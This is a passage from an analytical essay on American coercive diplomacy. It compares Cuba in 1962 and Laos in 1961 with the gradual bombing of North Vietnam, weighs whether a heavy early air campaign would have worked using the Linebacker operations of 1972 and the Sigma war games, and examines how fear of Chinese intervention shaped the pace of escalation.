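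Kennedy's approach in his speech of 22 October was try-and-see by George's definitions. He demanded the removal of the missiles and hinted at further action, but he set no deadline and told Americans to expect "many months of sacrifice and self-discipline". He also vetoed an open threat of an American strike in a speech drafted for the United Nations.

The blockade took effect on 24 October. The night before, Kennedy had moved the line from 800 miles around Cuba to 500 to give the Soviets a few more hours to think, though the navy wanted to keep its ships out of reach of fighters based on the island. On the morning of the 24th, the Soviet ships nearest the line stopped or turned back. Kennedy let a Soviet tanker pass once it had identified itself, over the protests of advisers who thought that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would doubt his will. He also let an East German passenger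 ship through. The first ship the navy boarded, on 26 October, was the *Marucla*, a Lebanese-registered ship under charter to the Soviets. Kennedy chose it to enforce the blockade without directly affronting Moscow.

Kennedy kept these decisions to himself partly because of what had happened in Korea. *Presidential Control of Force* (George, 1967) reports that President Truman had let General Douglas MacArthur judge whether to keep fighting in North Korea if Chinese troops appeared. By mid-November 1950, Truman's chief advisers all thought MacArthur's forces were dangerously scattered, but none of them asked Truman to change the orders. The Chinese attacked later that month and drove MacArthur's army into a long retreat. Later presidents kept much closer control of limited wars.

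Kennedy's slow approach worked against ships on their way to Cuba. The navy also pursued Soviet submarines, harassing six of them and forcing them to surface. George suspects that this pursuit did most to convince Khrushchev that Kennedy was serious, though he admits the evidence is fragmentary. The blockade also had a built-in deadline, because a Soviet ship would reach the line at a predictable hour and Khrushchev would have to take the dangerous step of sending it across. This comes close to Schelling's ideal of an action that leaves the target the last chance to avoid harm.

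The blockade put much less pressure on Khrushchev over the 42 missiles already in Cuba, and Soviet crews used the week to rush them towards readiness. As in Vietnam, slow steps gave the target time to adapt.

On 26 October a Soviet embassy official suggested a trade to an American journalist: the Soviets would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev proposed much the same in a private letter that evening. The next morning he publicly asked for the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey as well. That day a missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba, and Kennedy began to fear that he was losing control of events. In the evening he sent his brother Robert to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy said that Washington needed a commitment by the next day, and that if the Soviets did not remove the missiles, the Americans would. He also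 offered the promise not to invade and a private assurance that the Jupiters, which were obsolete, would soon leave Turkey. Khrushchev accepted on 28 October.

The ultimatum probably hurried Khrushchev into a deal he was already looking for, and stopped him from holding out for a better one. George sees it as the step that turned a weak strategy into a strong one, but his own evidence suggests that it did somewhat less. Khrushchev opened the bargaining a day before he received any deadline. In a speech that December, he said that reports reaching him on the morning of 27 October had warned of an American attack within two or three days, so he was probably alarmed before he heard from Dobrynin. The ultimatum may also have been partly a bluff, since McNamara later said that he would next have recommended adding petroleum to the blockade, not an air strike.

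### Laos, 1961

In the spring of 1961 the Pathet Lao, communist insurgents with North Vietnamese support, were close to defeating the royal government of Laos. President Eisenhower had wanted to defeat them, but Kennedy asked only for a ceasefire and a neutral Laos. His opponents saw his first signs of compromise as an opportunity and launched a new offensive, so concessions offered before any show of force may well have looked weak.

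On 23 March Kennedy spoke publicly of possible American action, and military manoeuvres backed up the hint. On 19 April he ordered about 300 American advisers, who had been working as civilians, to put on uniforms and go with the Laotian army into the combat zones. Within days China and North Vietnam agreed to negotiate. George and colleagues call this a tacit ultimatum because Kennedy had made it known that he would not tolerate a complete defeat but had not said how far the insurgents could advance before he acted. They acknowledge that he may have been bluffing.

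A change of clothes, one of the smallest possible military steps, seems to have impressed Hanoi more than the first bombs did four years later.

### Early 1965 on George's conditions

George and colleagues listed eight conditions that favour strong coercive diplomacy. They found all eight in Laos and Cuba, and thought as many as six were missing or weak in Vietnam. They described these judgments as impressionistic.

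| Condition | Cuba, October 1962 | Vietnam, February–April 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong American motivation | Present | Present, but spread over several aims |
| Balance of motivation in America's favour | Present, helped by a limited demand and concessions | Absent |
| Clear American objective | Present: the missiles out, and no more | Absent: several aims, which shifted |
| Sense of urgency | Present: the missiles were nearly ready | Absent |
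| Enough support at home | Present | Doubtful, and Johnson knew it |
| Usable military options | Present | Present |
| Opponent's fear of unacceptable escalation | Present | Judged absent |
| Clear terms of settlement | Present, with a way to check compliance | Absent |

Johnson never set Hanoi a deadline or explicitly threatened it with heavier punishment if it refused. For some weeks officials hinted that the bombing might spread to North Vietnam's industry. By mid-April Hanoi and Moscow had called the bluff, and Washington backed away from the threat. Johnson would have struggled to create urgency in any case. The missiles in Cuba were about to become operational, whereas the war in South Vietnam would have continued even if Hanoi had cut off its help overnight.

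The American demand that Hanoi stop assisting the Viet Cong, though modest on paper, required Hanoi to stand aside while the United States helped Saigon destroy them, just when Hanoi thought it was close to winning. Johnson was asking North Vietnam's leaders to give up the reunification of their country, whereas Kennedy had asked Khrushchev to give up a recent gamble in Cuba.

The inducements were just as unequal. Khrushchev got a pledge not to invade Cuba and the removal of the missiles in Turkey. Johnson offered economic aid in a speech at Johns Hopkins University in April 1965, and said privately that Ho Chi Minh could not resist it. George and Simons suspect that Hanoi saw the offer as a public bribe to desert the Viet Cong.

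George's judgment on fear of escalation looks the weakest of the eight. He and his colleagues surmised that Hanoi did not expect unlimited bombing or an invasion. But the party documents Asselin studied suggest that Hanoi's leaders feared a wider war and refused anyway. That makes the balance of motivation a better explanation for the failure than the bombing not being threatening enough.

### Ellsberg's objection

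Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, argued that the two cases differed in so many ways that Cuba should never have served as a guide to Vietnam. He doubted that it had until he reread Robert Kennedy's memoir of the missile crisis. In it, McNamara recommended the blockade as limited pressure that could be increased as circumstances warranted, which was almost exactly the argument later made for Option C. In both crises the Joint Chiefs wanted a heavy first attack and warned that anything less would fail. They had been wrong about Cuba, and Ellsberg thought officials may have remembered this when the Chiefs repeated the warning about Vietnam.

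He was clearest about the difference in what American forces could do if the target refused. In Cuba, they could destroy the missile sites or, at worst, invade the island, so Kennedy was threatening to take by brute force what he was asking for. In Vietnam, no amount of bombing could remove northern soldiers and organisers from the South, so Johnson could only threaten to keep hurting North Vietnam.

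Officials drew up lists of what Hanoi should do, such as withdrawing its units and ending radio contact with the Viet Cong, but they never gave Hanoi a precise version. Ellsberg says they were unsure whether Hanoi could do these things and disagreed about how much they were worth. They also feared that stating a demand would make it harder to compromise later. He adds that the gradual plan attracted advisers with different aims partly because it left open what the talks would be about. So both the vague demands and the slow pace came from a government that had not agreed on how much it wanted to win.

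Hanoi could also follow American politics. In 1962 leaders in Congress pressed Kennedy to be tougher on Cuba. In 1964 Johnson won a landslide against an opponent who wanted to bomb North Vietnam. Ellsberg thought the election had taught Hanoi that the American public did not want a large war in Asia. He thought Hanoi would have known this however quickly or slowly the bombing escalated.

He had no more faith in the fast alternative. He pointed out that even in Cuba, the Soviets shipped home about a third more missiles than American intelligence had located, so an accurate surprise strike would have missed some. He expected the Chiefs' plan for Vietnam to bring disaster. He gives no evidence from Hanoi for that prediction, and he wrote as a disillusioned former official, but his list of differences between the two cases does not depend on it.

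### Small steps, no deadline, or too large a demand?

Cuba and Laos refute the claim that small steps always look irresolute, but they do not show that the pace of early 1965 was harmless. George and colleagues thought that the slow air operations weakened what little urgency Washington had conveyed. Kennedy's steps in Cuba were small, but he took them within a week, while invasion forces gathered in plain view.

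An ultimatum might not have worked either, although the lack of a deadline is a more attractive explanation and critics of Johnson have argued that he should have issued an ultimatum. Of the four attempts in the 1994 edition that used an open or tacit ultimatum, two failed badly. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil while demanding that it leave China, and Japan went to war instead. In January 1991 Iraq ignored a deadline to leave Kuwait. The coercer must also be willing to act if a deadline is ignored. George and Simons suggest that Johnson held back from an ultimatum because he did not want to order all-out attacks if Hanoi refused, given the risk of Chinese and Soviet intervention. Letting a deadline pass without acting would have shown weak resolve far more plainly than a slow bombing campaign.

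The size of the demand explains more. Hanoi was a target in both Laos and Vietnam, so of the cases here, these two come closest to a controlled comparison. In 1961 Hanoi accepted a ceasefire that left its essential interests in Laos intact. In 1965 it refused a demand that threatened its main national goal, although the military pressure was much heavier. Its allies' positions had also changed by 1965. China was recovering from the economic collapse that had weakened it in 1961, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to broker the Laos settlement, was strengthening its ties with Hanoi. Still, it is difficult to see how faster bombing or a fixed date would have made the 1965 demand acceptable.

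Johnson could have demanded less, as Kennedy had in Laos. But the two sides were fighting over who would govern South Vietnam, and no compromise seemed possible. Coercion might have succeeded if the demand had been small enough for Hanoi to accept, but settling for so little might have meant losing the war.

### What the counts can prove

George and Simons count two clear successes (Laos and Cuba), three failures (Japan, Vietnam and Iraq) and two ambiguous results (the Reagan administration's pressure on Libya and Nicaragua), a clear success rate of 29 percent. *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (2003), a collection edited by Robert Art and Patrick Cronin, found a rate of roughly one in three in its case studies of American attempts after the Cold War. By both counts, coercive diplomacy usually fails. Neither count sorts the attempts by the size or speed of their steps, so the rates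 don't show how often coercive diplomacy would have failed at a different pace.

The numbers also depend on judgment. In 1971 George wrote that Johnson had in effect demanded that Hanoi undo what it had achieved. The 1994 edition classes Vietnam, like Laos, as a case where Washington asked an opponent only to stop what it was doing. Since George could classify the most important failure either way, a table of seven cases deserves little weight.

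George's favourable conditions raise a similar problem. The 1994 edition singles out four. The opponent believes that the coercer cares more, that time is short and that worse is coming, and the terms of settlement are clear. Laos and Cuba had all four, and no other case clearly had more than one, so the cases cannot show which of the four mattered or whether three would have been enough. Both successes were also Kennedy's, came within eighteen months of each other, and depended on Khrushchev's willingness to settle. George knew that reasoning from such conditions could become circular. Saying after a failure that the threat was not credible enough explains nothing without records of how the target weighed it, and in 1971 he had few such records from Moscow or Hanoi.

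Levy adds that these studies include only cases in which leaders chose to try coercive diplomacy, and omit crises in which a president considered the odds and decided to do something else. If leaders tend to try it only when some of the conditions already hold, the studies will understate how much those conditions matter.

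## The 1972 bombing and whether a heavy early blow would have worked

In December 1972 American B-52s bombed the Hanoi area for eleven days, and a month later North Vietnam signed a peace agreement. Many American air commanders concluded that a similar effort in the spring of 1965, against the 94 targets on the Joint Chiefs' list, would have won the war. Clodfelter (1987) wrote the history *Air Power and Limited War* while serving as an Air Force officer. He found this belief throughout the service and thought it mistaken.

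The commanders' claim depends on American aircraft being able to destroy the targets quickly in 1965, and on the damage either hurting Hanoi more than it was prepared to bear or stopping the supplies its side needed to fight in the South. It also depends on Hanoi being unable to replace its losses and on Washington offering terms that Hanoi could accept. The campaigns of 1972 seemed to confirm all four premises.

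### Linebacker I

On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with 120,000 troops and more than 600 tanks and heavy guns. Only about 6,000 American combat troops were still in the South. President Nixon did not want to send more, so he relied on air and naval power, which he used gradually at first. In April, Operation Freedom Train moved the bombing north in stages and included one B-52 raid on Haiphong's oil stores as a warning. On 2 May, with the invasion still advancing, Hanoi's negotiator Le Duc Tho told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that the North would not pull back.

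Nixon announced on 8 May that the navy would mine North Vietnam's ports. Two days later American aircraft began Linebacker I, which lasted until 23 October. Its aims were to destroy war supplies already in the North, keep more from arriving, and stop men and equipment from reaching the battlefields. Commanders could attack nearly any valid military target, a freedom that Johnson had never given them. They also had laser-guided bombs, and on 26 May one flight of fighters destroyed three storage buildings with three of them.

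The Air Force sent small groups of bombers with large escorts. On the first day, 32 aircraft struck a bridge and a railway yard in Hanoi, with 58 more in support. From August, planners scheduled 48 Air Force strike sorties a day in the far north. American aircraft dropped about 155,000 tons of bombs on North Vietnam between April and October, roughly a quarter of the Rolling Thunder total. The Air Force lost 44 aircraft to enemy defences during Linebacker I. By American estimates, the mines cut monthly imports by sea from 250,000 tons to almost nothing, and the bombing cut those by land from 160,000 tons to 30,000.

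The invasion had stalled by June, and in September South Vietnamese troops retook the provincial capital of Quang Tri. On 8 October Tho dropped Hanoi's long-standing demand that a coalition replace the government of South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu. He accepted a ceasefire that left political questions for the Vietnamese to settle later. The Americans had also conceded that northern troops could stay in the South. Nixon told Hanoi on 22 October that the text was complete, and the next day he stopped the bombing north of the 20th parallel, which runs south of Hanoi.

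### Linebacker II

Thieu refused to sign an agreement that left northern troops in his country, and he demanded 69 changes. Kissinger presented them all to Tho in November, Tho answered with his own demands, and by mid-December the talks had broken down. Nixon wanted an agreement before Congress met in January, when he expected it to end the war. On 14 December he ordered B-52 raids on Hanoi. Clodfelter describes these raids as an attack on the North's will, whereas Linebacker I had attacked its capacity to fight. Nixon also wanted the raids to show Thieu that the United States would keep defending the South.

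On 18 December, 129 B-52s set out in three waves, and North Vietnamese missiles shot down three. The bombers used much the same routes for three nights, and on the third night the North shot down six out of 99. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the B-52s, cut the force to about 30 a night and varied the routes. After a 36-hour pause for Christmas, 120 bombers struck ten targets within fifteen minutes. In all, the B-52s flew more than 700 sorties and the North shot down 15 bombers, a loss rate of about 2 percent per sortie. By the North's count, the raids killed about 1,300 people in Hanoi and 305 in Haiphong. On 28 December Hanoi accepted Nixon's conditions for new talks, and the raids ended the next day.

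The agreement of 27 January 1973 differed little from the October draft. In *Bombing to Win*, Pape counts about twelve changes and calls them cosmetic. The new text no longer described a planned national council as an "administrative structure", which had sounded to Saigon like a coalition government. It mentioned the demilitarised zone between North and South, somewhat improved ceasefire inspections, and let Saigon sign without formally recognising the southern communists. Northern troops stayed in the South. Hanoi had accepted the substance of the agreement in October, before any B-52 flew over the city.

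The December raids may have done as much to persuade Thieu to accept the agreement as to persuade Hanoi. Nixon told Thieu that the United States would sign without him if necessary and then end its aid, but also promised to retaliate if the North broke the agreement. Clodfelter thinks the raids made that promise believable. They also enraged Congress, so Thieu had more reason to fear losing American aid if he held out.

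### Why airmen saw proof

Years of talks had produced nothing, but Hanoi made large concessions within five months of the start of heavy bombing. General John Vogt, who commanded the Air Force's fighters in both 1972 campaigns, thought Linebacker I had left the North ready to settle and that Nixon had stopped it too soon. Sir Robert Thompson, a British expert on guerrilla war, believed Hanoi would have taken any terms after the December raids.

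The airmen's best evidence is the timing of Hanoi's return to the talks. In early January 1973, Democrats in both houses of Congress voted by large margins to cut off money for the war once American prisoners were free and the troops could leave safely. If Hanoi had been under little pressure, it could have waited a few weeks for Congress to act. It settled instead, which suggests the raids had hurt it, though they only restored a bargain without improving it.

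Linebacker I, which brought the larger concessions, took five months, and the pace of bombing in the far north increased in August. The North had been building up stocks for more than three years, and Clodfelter thinks it felt the full effect of the bombing only as those stocks ran down. American intelligence still believed that communist forces could have fought for another two years at their September level. If this was a victory for heavy bombing, it came through slow exhaustion, whereas the 1965 plan relied on shock.

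A critic of gradualism could fairly point out that in the spring of 1972 small steps failed and a heavier campaign then worked against the same enemy. Pape attributes the difference to the targets, arguing that Freedom Train only threatened worse to come, whereas Linebacker I cut off the supplies the invasion needed. But the bombing grew heavier at the same time, the navy mined the ports, and the invasion began to fail, so we can't tell from the comparison which change mattered most.

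### Two rival explanations

Pape argues in *Bombing to Win* that the bombing worked in 1972 because Hanoi had switched from guerrilla warfare to an invasion with tanks and artillery. The invasion used several thousand tons of fuel and ammunition a day, whereas communist forces in 1968 had used a few hundred. An army in the middle of a battle cannot put off fighting when supplies run short, as guerrillas can. At An Loc, a town north of Saigon, the besiegers fired about 8,000 shells a day in April and fewer than 300 a day by early June. Pape classifies the bombing as denial because it convinced Hanoi that its invasion would fail.

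Hanoi's choices support him. In early May, while its troops were advancing, it refused to discuss a ceasefire that would have left both armies where they stood. In October it accepted one, although it held less ground by then. A smaller American demand was therefore not enough by itself, and Hanoi seems to have accepted because its military position had worsened.

It is less certain how much of that change came from bombing the North. B-52s and fighters also attacked the invading troops inside South Vietnam, and that bombing probably did more to stop them in the first weeks, when the North still had large stocks of supplies. The South Vietnamese general Ngo Quang Truong said that Kontum and An Loc could not have held without the American air force. South Vietnamese soldiers also had to hold their ground. This fits Pape's argument, since he counts battlefield bombing as part of denial, but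 it makes 1972 weaker evidence for a plan to bomb the North alone.

Clodfelter agrees that the conventional invasion made the North vulnerable, and adds that Johnson and Nixon had different aims. He calls an aim positive if force can achieve it and negative if achieving it requires holding force back. Johnson's positive aim was an independent, stable, non-communist South Vietnam. His negative aims, which led him to restrict the bombing, included keeping China and the Soviet Union out of the war and protecting his social programmes at home.

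Nixon's positive aim was to withdraw without abandoning the South to an imminent communist takeover, which was much less than Johnson had wanted. He also had fewer reasons to hold back, because by 1972 China and the Soviet Union both wanted better relations with Washington and most American ground troops had gone home. His main worry was running out of time and support before he could reach a settlement. On this account, Nixon's heavy bombing resulted partly from his better position, which Johnson could not have created simply by escalating the bombing faster.

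### Could an early blow have done enough damage?

The first premise, that American aircraft could have destroyed the targets quickly, is largely sound. The original plan for the 94 targets allowed sixteen days, and later versions allowed more time for bad weather. Between August and October 1967, American aircraft struck nearly all the remaining industrial and transport targets around Hanoi, Haiphong and the Chinese border in a twelve-week "sharp knock". A campaign in 1965 would have lacked the guided bombs of 1972, but it would have faced weaker defences and, weather permitting, could probably have hit most of the targets on the list.

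It is much less likely that the damage would have made Hanoi give in. According to Pape's *Bombing to Win*, industry produced only about 12 percent of the North's national income in 1965, and the Joint Chiefs' first list included just eight industrial plants. When the United States destroyed the main power stations in 1967, some 2,000 portable generators made up for the lost power. American intelligence found no sign that the hardship was changing Hanoi's policy. Pape treats the 1967 attack as a fair test of a heavy blow. The North had had time to prepare, but that cannot explain why it had so little industry to lose.

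Some airmen wanted harsher attacks, but General John McConnell, the Air Force chief, thought bombing the dikes that protected the rice fields would be "a pretty fruitless operation", and a Defense Department paper expected it to destroy only a fifth of the crop. Communist forces lost at least 600,000 people between 1965 and 1974, about 3 percent of the North's prewar population, without giving up. Pape does not completely rule out that attacks on cities would have worked, but only about 10 percent of the population lived in large towns, and Hanoi's leaders already expected in 1965 to lose their capital and meant to fight on.

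### What the southern forces needed

The other route to success was to cut off supplies to the war in the South, but communist forces there needed so little from the North that this was unlikely to work, however fast the bombing escalated. Pape puts their total needs between 1965 and 1968 at no more than about 380 tons a day, most of which they obtained locally. Estimates of what they needed from the North ranged from 15 to 34 tons a day, while a single American infantry division used at least 750.

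At the higher estimate of 34 tons a day, the roughly 300,000 communist troops in the South in August 1967 each needed about 100 grams a day from the North. Twelve trucks carrying three tons each could deliver a day's supplies for the whole force. The troops could also stockpile, because they started 88 percent of the fighting and the average battalion fought on only one day in thirty.

The CIA estimated that traffic on Route 15, one of the main roads south, used 10 percent of the road's capacity in the summer of 1967. If the road could carry 100 tons, the traffic needed only 10. Bombing had reduced capacity by at most 25 percent, which would leave at least 75 tons. Bombing twice as effective would still leave at least 50 tons, five times the need. To reduce traffic at all, the bombers would have had to destroy more than 90 percent of the road's capacity and keep it destroyed.

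The 1972 cuts were about that deep, leaving imports of 30,000 tons a month, or about 1,000 tons a day. An army that uses several thousand tons a day cannot keep attacking for long on that, particularly when civilians need some of it. But the southern forces needed only 34 tons a day in the 1960s. If the United States had cut imports just as deeply in 1965, Hanoi could have supplied the guerrilla war with about 3 percent of what still came in.

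The estimate of 34 tons may be too low. Walt Rostow, who became Johnson's national security adviser in 1966, told Clodfelter that everybody had been "dead wrong" about the scale of the supply operation. He pointed to the large amounts that had come through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. Even if the true figure was ten times as high, the forces would have needed only 340 of the 1,000 tons. Bombing North Vietnam also could not have stopped goods that landed in Cambodia.

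### Replacements and terms

The airmen have a better case on the ports. In the Johnson years the Defense Department estimated that unlimited bombing and mining would still leave the North able to import 7,200 tons a day, well above the 4,200 tons it was importing. The figures for 1972 suggest that this estimate greatly understated what mining and bombing could do. But China added to their effect in 1972 by stopping all shipments to the North for three weeks after the mining and refusing for three months to let Soviet goods cross its territory. It is hard to say how much would have got through in 1965 if China had cooperated fully with the North.

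Shrader (1997), in *Targeting National Security*, disputes Pape's theory of denial and proposes one in which pace matters more. He argues that a state becomes open to coercion when it loses security faster than it can restore it. A sudden blow has an advantage by that test because it leaves less time for repair. But from 1965 to 1968 the North's allies gave it about $600 million in economic aid and $1 billion in military aid, while the bombing did some $370 million of measurable damage. A faster campaign would have had to outpace both that aid and the North's own repairs.

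Even if the 1972 bombing had hurt Hanoi much more, it would still be poor evidence that the same bombing would have won Johnson's terms in 1965, because Nixon settled for less. Johnson wanted Hanoi to give up the war for the South. Nixon accepted a ceasefire that left northern troops in the South, and the North conquered it in 1975.

### The Sigma war games

American officials had rehearsed the bombing before it began. Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon ran the Sigma war games, in which officials and officers played the governments in an imagined war in Southeast Asia. The players included McGeorge Bundy, General Earle Wheeler, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 1964, and General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief before McConnell. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) recounts how the American side repeatedly tried and failed to bomb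 the North into giving up. The games predicted a long and costly war with political trouble at home.

The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964) concerns a game that ran from 6 to 9 April, with three teams of about fifteen players. Robert Johnson, a former State Department official who ran a study of escalation that year, described a game that may or may not have belonged to the Sigma series. Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam and answered the bombing by sending more troops south. The game ended with the Americans still bombing while the South's position grew worse. Kempster (1985) reported in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* that Johnson's committee had from the start doubted the case for bombing.

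LeMay, Bundy and McNamara attacked the Sigma games as useless and biased. One complaint was that the design gave too little weight to air power. McNamara objected that it stressed human emotions over rational calculations of damage. The complaint about air power has some merit, because umpires in this kind of game decide what each raid achieves, and umpires who doubt bombing will tend to produce games in which it fails. McNamara's objection looks weak in hindsight, because Hanoi absorbed enormous damage and kept fighting.

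The games correctly predicted Hanoi's response to the bombing that Johnson ordered. They are weaker evidence about a heavy early blow, because neither Schneider and Ganz nor Kempster describes a game in which the Americans attacked the whole target list in the first few weeks. In 1964 George Ball, the State Department official who had argued against escalation, asked Rusk why the government was considering air attacks when a recent game had shown that they did not work.

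### How much the pace explains

The slow pace of the bombing probably explains many of the American aircraft losses and why so much of the North's oil survived, but it explains little of Hanoi's refusal to stop the war. The North had few factories to lose, the guerrillas needed very little from the North, and Johnson was demanding more than any later bombing obtained.

A violent attack in the spring of 1965 might still have shaken Hanoi's leaders in ways that bomb tonnage doesn't measure. But they could also choose how to fight. The heavy bombing of 1972 succeeded against an invasion they had decided to launch, and after a heavy blow in 1965 they could have kept to guerrilla war for longer. A faster campaign would probably have failed sooner and lost fewer aircraft.

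## Small steps to avoid a wider war: China, Egypt and Ukraine

The United States might have lost fewer aircraft in a faster air campaign against North Vietnam, but that would not have been worth bringing China into the war. Johnson feared that outcome, and the danger of a wider war remains the best argument for small steps. The strength of that argument depends on why the other side behaves as it does and what it would have done under more pressure.

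### Two models of a hostile rival

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described two ways of understanding a rival. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and is testing how much others will put up with. A mild response encourages it to go further, and a firm one stops it. The standard example is Hitler in the 1930s.

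In the spiral model, the rival acts mostly out of fear. It arms to protect itself, but its weapons could also be used to attack, so its neighbours arm too, and it takes their reaction as proof that it was right to worry. Each government knows that its own intentions are defensive and assumes that the other side knows this too, so it mistakes the other's fear for hostility. The standard example is the lead-up to war in 1914.

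A firm response is therefore right against an aggressor and dangerous against a frightened rival, while a mild response calms a frightened rival and tempts an aggressor. Governments often cannot tell which kind they face, because both kinds build up their forces and make threats. In an invented example, a government expects these costs from its two options:

| | Rival is an aggressor | Rival is frightened |
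|---|---|---|
| Heavy response | 10 | 100 |
| Small steps | 40 | 5 |

If p is the chance that the rival is frightened, the expected loss is 10 + 90p for the heavy response and 40 − 35p for small steps. Small steps are better whenever p is above 0.24, so a government can be 70 percent sure that it faces an aggressor and still be right to move slowly. If a spiral could end in nuclear war, the loss from a heavy response to a frightened rival is far above 100, which strengthens the case for small steps. Evidence that the rival was probably an aggressor is therefore not enough to show that small steps were a mistake.

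The example assumes that a frightened rival will notice that the steps are small. *Understanding Escalation*, a RAND study (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), gives a reason to doubt this. It found that in the Cuban missile crisis each government overestimated the other's readiness to fight, and that Khrushchev did not see the blockade as a moderate choice. It concluded that governments in a crisis should not count on a rival to interpret restraint correctly.

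### How China warned Washington

China's early warnings about Vietnam were cautious. In January 1964, a North Vietnamese journal wrote that Americans who invaded the North would have to cope with China as well. *The Sino-Vietnamese Effort to Limit American Actions in the Vietnam War* (Cohen, 1965), a CIA study, reports that the Chinese reprinted the article without that passage. Cohen thought they wanted to deter air strikes on the North without making Washington believe that Chinese troops were about to intervene, since that might provoke an attack on China.

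In August 1964 American aircraft bombed North Vietnam for the first time, in reprisal for reported attacks on US destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. *China and the Escalation of the Vietnam War* (Lin, 2004) reports that China put air and naval units in its south on alert, moved four air divisions and an anti-aircraft division close to the border, and sent MiG fighters to Hanoi. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013) describes such open deployments as a regular part of Chinese deterrence, in which Beijing lets the opponent see its forces move while its officials and newspapers issue increasingly explicit warnings.

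The United States had no embassy in Beijing, so the two governments talked through their ambassadors in Warsaw. In February 1965 the Chinese side said there that it would "definitely not sit idly by" if the Americans spread the war to North Vietnam. American officials recognised the words, because Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, had used them before China entered the Korean War. That same month the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, threatened in an editorial to extend the front "from Vietnam to Korea". Allen Whiting, a State Department analyst whose job was to look for the kind of signals Washington had missed in 1950, pointed to the MiGs, the new airfields near the border and the sharper warnings. Lin writes that senior officials took him seriously.

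Zhou also tried to reassure Washington. On 2 April he told Muhammad Ayub Khan, the president of Pakistan, that China would not start a war with the United States but would resist to the end if the Americans brought the war to China, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and Muhammad Ayub Khan* (1965). Ayub was preparing to visit Washington. In the archive's *Discussion between Zhou Enlai, Nguyen Van Hieu and Nguyen Thi Binh* (1965), Zhou says he gave Ayub four sentences to pass on, the first being that China would never launch a war against the United States. Johnson postponed the visit, and at the end of May the Chinese gave the message to a British diplomat in Beijing instead.

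Zhou was more specific with fellow communists. Mazarr and colleagues recount that in March 1965 he told Nicolae Ceausescu, the Romanian party leader, how China would answer each American step. If the Americans bombed the whole of North Vietnam or blockaded its coast, China would send arms and supplies and might let volunteers fight. If they bombed Chinese air bases, China would "resist", though he did not say how. Zhou hinted that China would fight a total war if the Americans started one, as it had fought them in Korea.

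Washington understood much of this by the summer. In his study of 9 June, Cohen inferred that Chinese ground troops would definitely enter the war if the Americans sent large ground forces across the 17th parallel, the line between the two Vietnams, and Hanoi could not cope and asked for help. He found China's position ambiguous on air strikes against its own bases. That month Chinese leaders made a similar promise to a visiting North Vietnamese general, according to *Washington Deterred* (Walton, 2002). If American troops invaded the North, Chinese troops would act as Hanoi's reserve and help to defend it or counterattack. If the Americans gave only air and naval support to a South Vietnamese invasion, China would respond with its own air force and navy.

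In Warsaw, the Americans responded with assurances that they had no aggressive intentions towards China or North Vietnam, and in May 1966 Ambassador John Gronouski told his Chinese counterpart that American pilots had orders to stay out of Chinese airspace. *Sino-American Relations and the Vietnam War* is one of several works that interpret these exchanges as a bargain.

That study (2009) argues that both governments feared a clash and reached a tacit understanding, mostly through public signals, to limit their involvement. Lin finds that a similar understanding existed by the middle of 1965.

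Under this understanding, Chinese and American forces killed one another for several years without either government treating it as a war between them. About 320,000 Chinese troops served in North Vietnam, with up to 170,000 there at once, and more than 150,000 of the total served in anti-aircraft units that fired on American aircraft. According to Walton, they worked mostly north of Hanoi and apparently never south of the 20th parallel. American officials rarely mentioned them in public.

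### How Korea shaped the bombing

In May 1964, Johnson told Senator Richard Russell, "I don't want another Korea." That December, when Maxwell Taylor doubted that Hanoi and Beijing would hit back, Johnson asked, "Didn't MacArthur say the same?" At that meeting he dropped Option B, the fast squeeze. According to Lin, it would have opened with major air attacks on targets such as Phuc Yen, a MiG base near Hanoi. Johnson's advisers thought this would probably lead to a fight with Chinese aircraft and then, step by step, to a ground war.

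Most of those advising Johnson were less worried about China than he was. In February 1965 the CIA thought China might send some "volunteers" to North Vietnam but would probably avoid anything likely to bring major American attacks on its own territory. The Joint Chiefs thought they could manage the risk. Eisenhower told Johnson to worry less about China and, if it entered the war, to hit it from the air at once, with tactical nuclear weapons if necessary. But George Ball and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, warned that prolonged bombing of the North would probably lead to a clash with China.

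In late March the CIA reported that part of the intelligence community expected China to send combat troops before Hanoi was forced to negotiate. This should have troubled the supporters of heavy bombing, because if it was right, no pace of bombing could force Hanoi to negotiate without first bringing China into the war.

Walton suspects that Johnson's advisers, unsure how they wanted to fight the war, were also glad that China's warnings gave them an excuse to reject options they already disliked. In that sense, he writes, American leaders "wanted" to be deterred. This fits Rosen's picture of reluctant officials, and fear of China may therefore explain less of the slow pace than the officials' own words suggest.

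### Whether China would have fought

Walton argues that Washington was far too cautious about China. China had entered the Korean War because American armies near its border threatened its capital and main industrial region, but nothing vital lay just north of Vietnam. By the 1960s China had also quarrelled with the Soviet Union, suffered one of the worst famines in history and filled its army with inexperienced conscripts. The Joint Chiefs estimated in 1964 that China could supply only thirteen infantry divisions for a dry-season offensive in Southeast Asia, without heavy artillery or armour. From 1966 the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign against his opponents in the party, brought the country close to civil war.

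But China had a record of fighting even when it was weak. Godwin and Miller count four times, excluding the disputes over Taiwan, when Beijing openly deployed major forces to deter an opponent. In Korea in 1950, India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979, the opponent did not back down and China went to war. The fourth was the deployment to North Vietnam, which Beijing could count as a success because American ground troops stayed south of the 17th parallel. Three wars are a small sample, but they give little support to the idea that China was bluffing.

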